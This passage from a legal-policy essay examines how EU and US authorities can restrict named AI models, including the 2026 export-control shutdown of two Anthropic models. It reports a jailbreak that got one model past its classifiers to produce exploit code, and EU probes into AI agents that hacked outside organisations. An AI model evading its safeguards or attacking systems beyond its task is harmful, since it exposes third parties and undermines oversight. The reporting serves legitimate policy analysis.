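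The Commission can restrict any general-purpose model, whether or not it is in the systemic-risk category. Designating a model therefore does not ban it, and is not required before a ban.

The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) objected to this power when it was still a draft. The technology industry group argued that the Act allows such measures only against AI systems, meaning finished products, and not the models inside them. It also complained that providers had no right to be heard first, and that the measures might be technically unworkable for open-source models.

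The Commission kept the power to order interim measures, and the final article on them does not mention a hearing. Providers may still have a right to one under general EU product law. The AI Act's preamble, in the unofficial copy kept by Springlex (2024), gives them the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. That regulation normally requires a hearing but lets authorities skip it in urgent cases, which are the cases where the Commission would use interim measures. In an emergency, the Commission could probably act faster than the DEA, which must give 30 days' notice. But the Commission would need some evidence that the provider had broken the Act, while a temporary drug listing requires no evidence of a violation. The Commission's order would also bind only that provider.

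According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It generally has five years from the infringement to impose the fine, although steps in an investigation can restart that period.

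### Why this is not criminal law

The Commission investigates the provider, decides whether it broke the rules and sets the fine. The process involves no prosecutor or criminal court, so a provider found in breach does not get a criminal record. The Act also sets no prison term for breaching these duties.

The EU could not easily have used criminal penalties instead. It has no general criminal code and no prisons, and criminal law is mainly the responsibility of its member states. The EU can require them to create particular offences, but only in areas that its treaties allow. It usually penalises large companies with administrative fines, as it has long done in competition law.

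A fine can count as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial even if national law calls it administrative. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated a €6 million Italian competition fine this way, but found no violation because Italian judges had been able to review the fine fully. The AI Act provides a similar protection by letting the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

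### Practice up to December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under the AI Act so far, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. That list should cover models that entered by either route, so the lack of designations does not explain why it is missing. The Act lets the Commission protect trade secrets and confidential business information when it publishes the list. A list of models that are a crime to deploy could hardly leave anything out for that reason, because people need to know which models they may not deploy.

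The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under a different law, the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That designation covers a service with a great many users and does not classify the models behind it.

There are at least two likely reasons why the Commission has not used its power to designate models under the AI Act. First, the most powerful models already pass the computation threshold, so it only needs to designate the exceptions. Second, it has had other priorities. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February on an internal document that listed several planned rules as low priority, including one on the criteria for designation. The Commission can still designate models under the current Annex XIII, but providers will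 have to wait longer to learn how it would apply the annex's seven criteria, which have no set weights.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, although the Act requires the Commission to change it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

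It is unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and many of their models will be well behind the leaders. If the category is for the most advanced models, the threshold should go up. But better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a model below the threshold today may do things that only models above it could do in 2023. If the concern is what a model can do, there is a case for lowering the threshold or relying more on tests. An agency with a list of dangerous models would face the same choice if it listed them by class.

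The first test of the Commission's powers concerns companies' conduct rather than the classification of their models. In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and that formal proceedings could open that month.

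Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, as Constantin (2026) noted in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If an agent escapes while a company is testing an unreleased model, the company can argue that the Act does not yet cover the model. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the Commission expects providers to manage risks from then on. A law against deploying listed models would have a similar gap if "deploy" meant only releasing a model to the public.

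### A Commission list that does lead to prison

The EU already has a list of drugs that the Commission can extend and that member states must back with criminal penalties. A 2004 EU law requires member states to punish drug trafficking, and Directive (EU) 2017/2103 extended that law's definition of "drug" to include new psychoactive substances listed in an annex. These are mostly synthetic drugs that the United Nations drug treaties do not cover.

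The EU's drugs agency first assesses the substance's risks. The Commission then considers how widely people use the substance, how easily it could spread, and whether the harm it causes to health is life-threatening. If the risk is severe enough, the Commission adds the substance to the annex by a delegated act, which changes limited parts of a law without a full legislative process. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act within a set period. In 2022 the Commission used this power to add two synthetic stimulants, 3-MMC and 3-CMC.

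Member states then have up to six months to make trafficking in the substance a crime. The maximum sentence for the basic offences must be at least one to three years in prison. EU law does not require member states to punish people who possess a drug only for their own use. Member states, not the Commission, prosecute people who sell a listed substance, in national courts and under national law.

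This is quite close to a listing offence. The main difference from the US system is that a DEA listing changes federal criminal law directly, while the Commission's listing obliges each country to change its own. The EU could build an AI version with a directive that defined the offence and an annex that named the models. The directive would need a basis in the treaties, which is clear for drug trafficking but less so for AI. The treaties let the EU set minimum rules on "computer crime", and they allow criminal penalties that are essential to enforcing rules the EU has already harmonised. Either might be enough, although "computer crime" may not cover running a listed model on one's own computer, which is not much like hacking.

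The six-month delay would be a bigger practical problem. If the Commission had added Model A to such an annex on 1 June, deploying it could have stayed legal in some member states until December.

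## How the US government restricted named models in 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted two AI models by name. Unlike the European Commission, it had no law written to give it powers over AI models, and it used export controls instead, which Congress designed to keep sensitive goods and know-how out of foreign hands. The Commerce Secretary imposed the restriction in a private letter to the company that made the models and withdrew it 18 days later. Anyone who wilfully violated it could have faced prison.

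### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic had trained Fable 5, the public version, to refuse dangerous requests and had added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block exchanges that look like hacking.

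Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. "Foreign person" covered almost everyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's staff. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who represented a customer suing over the letter, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

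Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, called the order a misunderstanding and objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The shutdown also affected people who were using the models to find and fix security flaws. The European Commission had only recently gained access. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) quotes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calling export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it kept the models from allied governments just when they needed them for cyber defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift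 the restrictions.

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he named them in an annex, so for four days the government kept lists of both approved users and restricted models. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

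### What is known of the reasons

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the technical evidence. Officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but the company said that same evening that they had given it only verbal evidence.

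*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, relays a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had then refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On this account, the letter was a last resort because Anthropic was keeping a dangerous product on sale.

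Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. When it tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also said it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. In its view, the jailbreak had got some of these harmless requests past the classifiers but had not given access to the model's dangerous abilities.

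These accounts are partly compatible. The vulnerabilities may well have been minor, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. An official who saw someone get past them once could reasonably worry about the next attempt. That is probably the best factual argument for the letter. The argument would have been stronger if the government had treated other companies' models the same way, but it reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities. Some commentators suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

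Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), denied that a complaint from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the decision. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

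More is known about why the restriction ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work. In the letter of 30 June, which Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times saw, Lutnick also listed Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

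### How a letter can create a crime

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which civilian goods, software and technology need an export licence. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations. Many controls apply to items on a public list, but the list had no category for AI models. A rule from January 2025 would have added one for model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

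BIS can also control something that is not on the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a stated export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a broader public rule. However, BIS had never used one so broadly before.

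Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One is section 744.22 of the regulations, in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that they will support military intelligence in certain countries. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so applicants can usually expect to be refused.

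The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows the Commerce Secretary to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a person that an export needs a licence, according to the text on FindLaw. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

The criminal penalties are in a third provision, the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section (50 U.S.C. 4819), which makes it unlawful to violate any order issued under the Act. A person who does so wilfully faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The department can also impose civil fines after a hearing, without proving wilfulness. These can reach $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in the letter.

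An Anthropic manager could legally have opened a Fable 5 account for a customer in Toronto on 11 June. If the manager had read Lutnick's letter and opened the account on 13 June without a licence, that could have been a crime, with the same maximum sentence that usually applies to selling heroin. The only change between those dates was that an official had named the model in a letter, without a vote in Congress. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the manager knowingly broke the order, but probably not that Fable 5 was dangerous.

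The letter worked like a listing in these respects, but it restricted much less than a listing offence would. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving American customers if it could have identified them. The letter was also addressed only to Anthropic, and others could have become liable only through their dealings with the company, since the Act also forbids aiding a violation, or dealing in a controlled item while knowing of a violation. A cloud company that knew about the letter and kept selling Fable 5 to foreign customers might therefore have been at risk.

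Nobody was charged, because Anthropic complied. Any prosecutor would first have had to show that the letter was lawful, which was far from certain.

### Is using a model an export?

An export usually means sending something out of the country. The regulations also cover "deemed exports," in which a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner who is already in the United States. This is treated as sending it to the foreigner's home country. Lutnick's letter covered both kinds of export. But when a customer types a question to Fable 5, only the question and the answer cross the internet, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

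The government's case is simplest for people who can access the model's weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls because they are the actual technology. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights has plainly received that technology. But this argument applies to only some of the company's employees and none of its ordinary customers. Restricting access on this basis could also have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

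For customers, the government could argue that the model's answers are technology, which the regulations define broadly as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for a user abroad, the answer might qualify, and the user has clearly received it. Most answers would not qualify, so the government would also have to argue that it could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones while the safeguards were unreliable, and therefore had to stop them all.

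The government could also point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, giving that rival access seems similar to handing over the model gradually.

The critics mostly rely on past BIS statements. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on someone else's servers is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code. The law firm notes those opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access. Its supporters evidently thought BIS needed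 the extra power, although Congress sometimes passes a law only to remove doubt.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies to the distillation argument with an analogy to software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which is very hard to read. A skilled person can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code. The deemed-export rule still exempts object code, so apparently something does not count as a release just because someone could laboriously extract information from it. The essay also points out that the letter restricted the two models themselves, without identifying any dangerous outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help someone build.

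Under the existing regulations, the critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary customers. The government's argument about outputs is serious, but it would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick signed.

Open-weight models might be exempt from this kind of control. The regulations exclude software that its makers have published widely, and the essay suggests that Anthropic could have tried to use this exception even for Fable 5. It would be much easier to argue that the exception covers Model A, which 50,000 people had already downloaded.

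### A narrow rule and a worldwide ban

Even if access counts as an export, the rule that Lutnick cited is much narrower than the restriction he imposed. Section 744.22 concerns the intelligence branches of armed forces, and it names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with a small group of embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea. The letter required a licence for every foreign person everywhere, including people with no link to military intelligence, such as a nurse in Manchester who used Fable 5 to draft emails.

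The rule does cover a risk of "diversion", which gives the government an argument. A Chinese intelligence officer could use a front company in another country or borrow someone's login. If Anthropic cannot tell who its users really are, a ban limited to the named countries might achieve very little. Mayer Brown, which is otherwise doubtful about the letter, accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gives the finding of risk a factual basis. But it objects that nobody had used such a finding to justify requiring a licence for every country and every purpose. The government's reasoning would apply to almost any powerful online service, so it is hard to see what would then limit the rule.

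The second provision allows interim controls on technologies that the government has already identified under an earlier part of the same section. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* assigns the identification to a standing group of agencies, led by the President, that includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The process must include a public comment period.

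Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about this on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process and, if not, what authority he had to skip it. They also asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. He said none was necessary because other departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve is-informed letters. This is a fair description of how BIS normally issues such letters, but it leaves open whether anyone had identified the two models, or models like them, as emerging technologies before the department controlled them. Congress attached the interim power to technologies that had been through the identification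 process. The government could argue that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if it had to wait for public comment, but a court might not be willing to ignore the condition in the statute.

### The Legion lawsuit

A court nearly had to decide these questions. Legion LegalTech sued the US government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Legion as an American legal-technology firm with developers in Canada. The firm had built its platform on Fable 5 and had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

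Legion asked the court to cancel the order and bar the government from enforcing it. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. This second argument was probably weaker, because that protection comes from a statute Lutnick did not cite.

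The controls ended a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, quotes one of the firm's lawyers saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so if the department sends a similar letter to another company, the legal arguments will start over.

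### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which took a less restrictive approach to powerful models. The order created a category of "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials had 60 days, until early August, to develop the benchmark.

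A company can check its model against the EU's computation threshold by itself, but to find out how the model does on a secret test, it has to give the government the model or at least talk to officials. A reasonable argument for secrecy is that a published test of hacking ability could show attackers what to work on and help developers train their models to do well or badly on it.

The order directed agencies to create a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The details remain unpublished, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

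The order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it has no mechanism for stopping a release. On paper, a developer can ignore the framework and publish its model without waiting.

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability.

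Spencer Fane's lawyers argue that the framework is coercive in practice, because a company that declines to cooperate now knows that the government can respond with an order backed by criminal penalties. An October analysis in Lawfare also called the result a de facto licensing system. Kessler's remarks support this view. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who stayed outside the order's framework, and that the companies now knew this.

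Legally, this is closer to a list than to licensing, because a company could lawfully release a model until the department sent it a letter. Fear of a letter may still lead companies to behave as if they needed a licence, though they get less protection than a licence would give them. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval before releasing it. The department's letter arrived three days after the release.

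### The letter and a drug listing compared

Temporary scheduling is the closest equivalent in drug law because it also lets officials act before they have finished studying the danger. But the two procedures differ on most points that matter to someone trying to find out what the law forbids.

| | Temporary drug scheduling | The letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Published list | The DEA publishes a notice, and later the order, in the Federal Register | The department wrote privately to Anthropic, and the press obtained a copy |
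| Stated criteria | Three statutory factors, plus the findings for Schedule I | A risk of diversion to military intelligence, with no stated technical standard |
| General application | Everyone in the United States | Anthropic, and people who knowingly take part in a violation |
| Duration | Two years, with a possible one-year extension | "Until further notice"; withdrawn after 18 days |

The letter was not published, but that matters less than it would for a real list, because Anthropic was the only company that had to obey the letter and it had a copy. The government could not convict members of the public under a letter they had not seen.

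The lack of criteria is harder to defend. Other developers could not tell which abilities, or which kind of jailbreak, would bring them the same treatment. Anthropic had no published standard to meet to get its models back, so it had to negotiate. By comparison, a drug company whose product is in Schedule I can at least read the findings that put it there. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises, and the exact terms of those promises are not public.

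The letter's main advantage is speed. The whole restriction, from the first letter to the last, took less time than the 30 days' notice the DEA must give before a temporary listing begins. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, that much notice would have given foreign intelligence services a month to use it. When members of Congress pressed Kessler to write general rules, he made a broader version of this argument, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

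The department could create something closer to a list without a new statute. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical characteristics that concern it and publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category in the export regulations for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. The control would then bind every developer, and anyone who wilfully broke it would face the same criminal penalties. Because it would be an export control, an American company could still run even the most dangerous model in the category for customers in the United States.

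## How far Congress can let an agency decide what is a crime

Only Congress can create a federal crime. The Constitution gives it all federal legislative power, and the Supreme Court held in 1812 that federal judges cannot invent crimes. But when an agency listed a model as dangerous, deploying it would become a crime without a new vote in Congress. A defendant could argue that the agency had made a law, which only Congress may do.

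This argument relies on the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving its legislative power to anyone else. In practice, Congress can leave a great deal to an agency as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning enough guidance on what the agency should aim for and where its power ends. An AI listing statute with reasonably specific criteria would very probably survive, but a vague one would be riskier because several judges want a stricter rule for crimes.

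### Sheep, oil and chickens

The Supreme Court approved the basic structure of a listing offence in *United States v. Grimaud* (1911). Congress had authorised rules to protect the national forest reserves and had made it a crime to break those rules. The Secretary of Agriculture then required permits for grazing, and prosecutors charged Pierre Grimaud and another shepherd with grazing sheep in California's Sierra Forest Reserve without one. The shepherds argued that the Secretary had created the crime. The Court held that Congress had created it by making it an offence to break the rules and setting the maximum punishment, and that the Secretary had only filled in the details.

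The Court has struck down statutes for lack of an intelligible principle only twice, both times in 1935. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) described the two cases in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. One statute let the President ban shipments of certain oil but gave no criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond a general wish to revive the economy. The second case began when a jury convicted the Schechter brothers, who sold chickens in Brooklyn, of breaking the poultry code. Supporters of a stricter rule find it significant that both statutes carried criminal penalties, but the main problem was that Congress had given the President almost no guidance.

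### What Touby decided and left open

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, who had made the temporarily listed drug Euphoria, raised the question in 1991. They conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was an intelligible principle, but argued that Congress must give more specific guidance when an agency's decision can send people to prison.

The Supreme Court said its earlier cases were "not entirely clear" on this point, and it did not settle the question. It held unanimously that temporary scheduling would pass even a stricter test, because Congress had placed "multiple specific restrictions" on the Attorney General. He had to find an imminent hazard, consider three factors about abuse and public health, give 30 days' notice, consider any comments from the health department, and make all the findings required for Schedule I. A defendant could also challenge the order at trial.

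The Toubys also objected that the Attorney General should not both list drugs and prosecute people for making them. The Court replied that the separation of powers concerns the three branches of government, and that Congress may divide work within the executive branch as it likes. Congress could therefore let one department list AI models and prosecute people for deploying them. Congress might still prefer to separate the two jobs, since a prosecutor who can extend the list may be tempted to do so to win cases.

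*Touby* is the most useful precedent for an AI list because the offence there also depended on a list that the executive could add to. But the Court approved a particular set of limits and did not say which of them Congress could leave out.

### Gundy and Consumers' Research

*Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a much looser criminal delegation. A 2006 law required sex offenders to register, with up to ten years in prison for failing to do so. For people convicted before the law passed, Congress left it to the Attorney General to "specify the applicability" of the requirement. Herman Gundy, one of these people, argued that this let a prosecutor decide whether roughly half a million people had to register.

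Gundy lost, but no opinion had a majority. Four Justices upheld the law by reading it narrowly. In their view, Congress had required the Attorney General to register all the earlier offenders as soon as feasible, so he had discretion only over timing and practical details. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but was willing to reconsider the doctrine in another case. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by two others. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a Harvard Law Review comment on the 2025 case of the same name, notes that four Justices had thus signalled support for reviving the doctrine.

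In *Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to revive stricter limits on how much power Congress can give an agency. By six votes to three, it upheld a scheme that requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress had set no rate or maximum, and had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount. The Court asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, and whether courts and the public could tell if the agency had followed them.

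Congress had described the subsidised services as an "evolving level" that the FCC should revise as technology advanced. The challengers said this let the agency redefine its own job. The majority answered that the FCC could change the services but not the criteria for choosing them, and that a fixed definition would soon have become obsolete. The same reasoning should allow an AI statute to let an agency revise its tests as models improve, provided that Congress has fixed the kind of danger the agency tests for.

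All nine Justices in that decision also accepted that Congress must give an agency more guidance when it grants more power. Congress can give very little guidance to an agency defining a type of grain elevator, but must give a good deal to one whose decisions affect the whole economy. A power to ban AI models that hundreds of millions of people use is much closer to the second case.

### Should crimes have a stricter rule?

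Gorsuch's general argument is that the framers of the Constitution gave lawmaking to elected representatives so that voters would know whom to hold accountable. If Congress can pass difficult choices to an agency, its members can take credit for acting against a danger and avoid responsibility for what the agency does. He would let Congress set the policy and leave the executive to find facts and "fill up the details". The argument is stronger for crimes than for most other rules, because a person who breaks the agency's rule may go to prison.

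The Supreme Court had a chance to adopt such a rule in the case of Gregory Pheasant, who allegedly rode a dirt bike at night without a taillight on federal land in Nevada. Congress had authorised the Interior Department to make rules for the management, use and protection of public lands, and had made it a crime to break them knowingly and wilfully. The trial judge dismissed the taillight charge on nondelegation grounds, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *United States v. Pheasant* (2025). The appeals court refused to apply a heightened standard to criminal cases, according to *Pheasant v. United States*, a page from the libertarian Cato Institute.

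Two judges objected in October 2025 when the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *United States v. Pheasant*, as Bloomberg Law's *Two Ninth Circuit Judges Criticize Agency Power to Legislate* (2025) reported. A dissent in the rehearing order took up the idea that the guidance Congress must give depends on the power it grants. If so, the power to define crimes should require more guidance than most other powers do. A post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment had already suggested that lower courts might develop *Consumers' Research* in this direction. Berry (2026), in *Congress Can’t Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes*, urged the Supreme Court to take the case and stop agencies from creating crimes.

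On 7 December 2026 the Court declined to hear the case (Reason, *SCOTUS Passes on Another Nondelegation Case; Gorsuch Dissents*, 2026). Gorsuch was concerned that the power to make criminal law was moving to the President, according to Naham's *Gorsuch alarmed by 'shift' in 'criminal lawmaking' power to presidency, expresses 'regret'* (2026). In June the Court had turned away another nondelegation case, about refrigerants (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power*, 2026). A refusal to hear a case does not decide the legal question, so the one *Touby* left open is still open. But only four of the nine Justices need to agree to hear a case, and evidently fewer than four wanted to hear this one.

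There are good replies to Gorsuch. The Constitution gives Congress all its legislative powers in the same terms, with no separate rule for crimes. The Court refused to create a special nondelegation rule for taxes in 1928 and 1989, and it reaffirmed this in 2025. The framers guarded taxation especially closely, so if it gets no special rule, it is hard to see why criminal law should. A strict rule could also disrupt many statutes, since Congress often makes it a crime to break an agency's rules on food, securities, pollution or aviation.

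Justice Brett Kavanaugh answered the worry about accountability differently, arguing in his 2025 concurrence that voters can hold the President responsible for what executive agencies do. He worried more about independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot freely dismiss. That distinction has since lost most of its importance. *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (Totenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Court struck down most of the limits that protected these agencies' independence. An AI agency would probably answer to the President even if Congress wanted it to be independent. That would make the agency more accountable, but it would also make it easier for a President to use the list against a company he dislikes.

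Current law supports the replies, and Gorsuch does not seem to have the votes. A legislator drafting an AI statute should still take the argument seriously, because the Court's membership can change and a defendant facing years in prison has every reason to raise the issue. Specific criteria are also useful whatever the doctrine, because developers can see what to avoid and judges have a standard to check the agency's decisions against.

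### Why an agency could not use an existing statute

An agency that tried to avoid a fight in Congress by starting its list under an existing statute would probably fail because of the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts presume that Congress has not let an agency decide a matter of great political or economic significance unless the statute clearly grants that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The EPA had based the plan on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction", and the Court did not think those words clearly authorized a restructuring of the energy market.

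Mark and Scher, who studied the legal risks of AI regulation, have no doubt that a federal approval system for AI would raise a major question. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. Mark and Scher found no agency with the power to restrict open weights or API access in general. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology can write AI standards but cannot make anyone follow them.

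Mark and Scher also examined the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct supplies for national defence. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on this Act. One provision makes it a crime to hoard materials that the President has designated as scarce. A model's weights would be an odd material to designate, because anyone who has them can copy them at will. More fundamentally, Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, whereas a ban on deployment would restrict them. They concluded that the risk of losing in court was too high.

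The major questions doctrine looks weaker since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Court held that an emergency power to "regulate" imports did not allow the President to impose tariffs. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists six Justices behind the Court's opinion, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concluded that the doctrine "appears more tenuous" after the case. A weaker doctrine would not help an AI agency much, because the other three Justices in the majority reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

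Courts can reject an agency's ban if it doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of the statute, as happened with bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms agency decided that they counted as machine guns under an old statute, which made owning one punishable by up to ten years in prison. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) the Supreme Court held that they did not fit the statutory definition. A year later the Court upheld the same agency's rule on kits for building guns at home, because at least some kits fit the definition of a firearm. An agency can apply an old criminal statute to a new object if the words cover it, but no federal criminal statute has words that plainly cover dangerous AI models.

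The government's best argument would be that the list is a national security measure. Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, where Congress usually means to give the President room to act. That argument might help defend an export control, but it would be less convincing for a rule that sent an American to prison for running a model at home. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Gorsuch that broad emergency and national security powers invite abuse, but rejects his solution.

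Congress would therefore have to grant the power explicitly, and it should also write a special procedure for using it. A significant rule can face up to 90 days of White House review, then 30 to 60 days or more of public comment, then up to another 90 days of review, according to Mark and Scher. That totals seven to eight months, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. If the agency wants to send developers a standard questionnaire, getting approval for it can take up to 208 days. There are exceptions for emergencies and military matters, but opponents can challenge their use in court. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI rules from these requirements in the statute itself.

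### Which drug factors would work for AI

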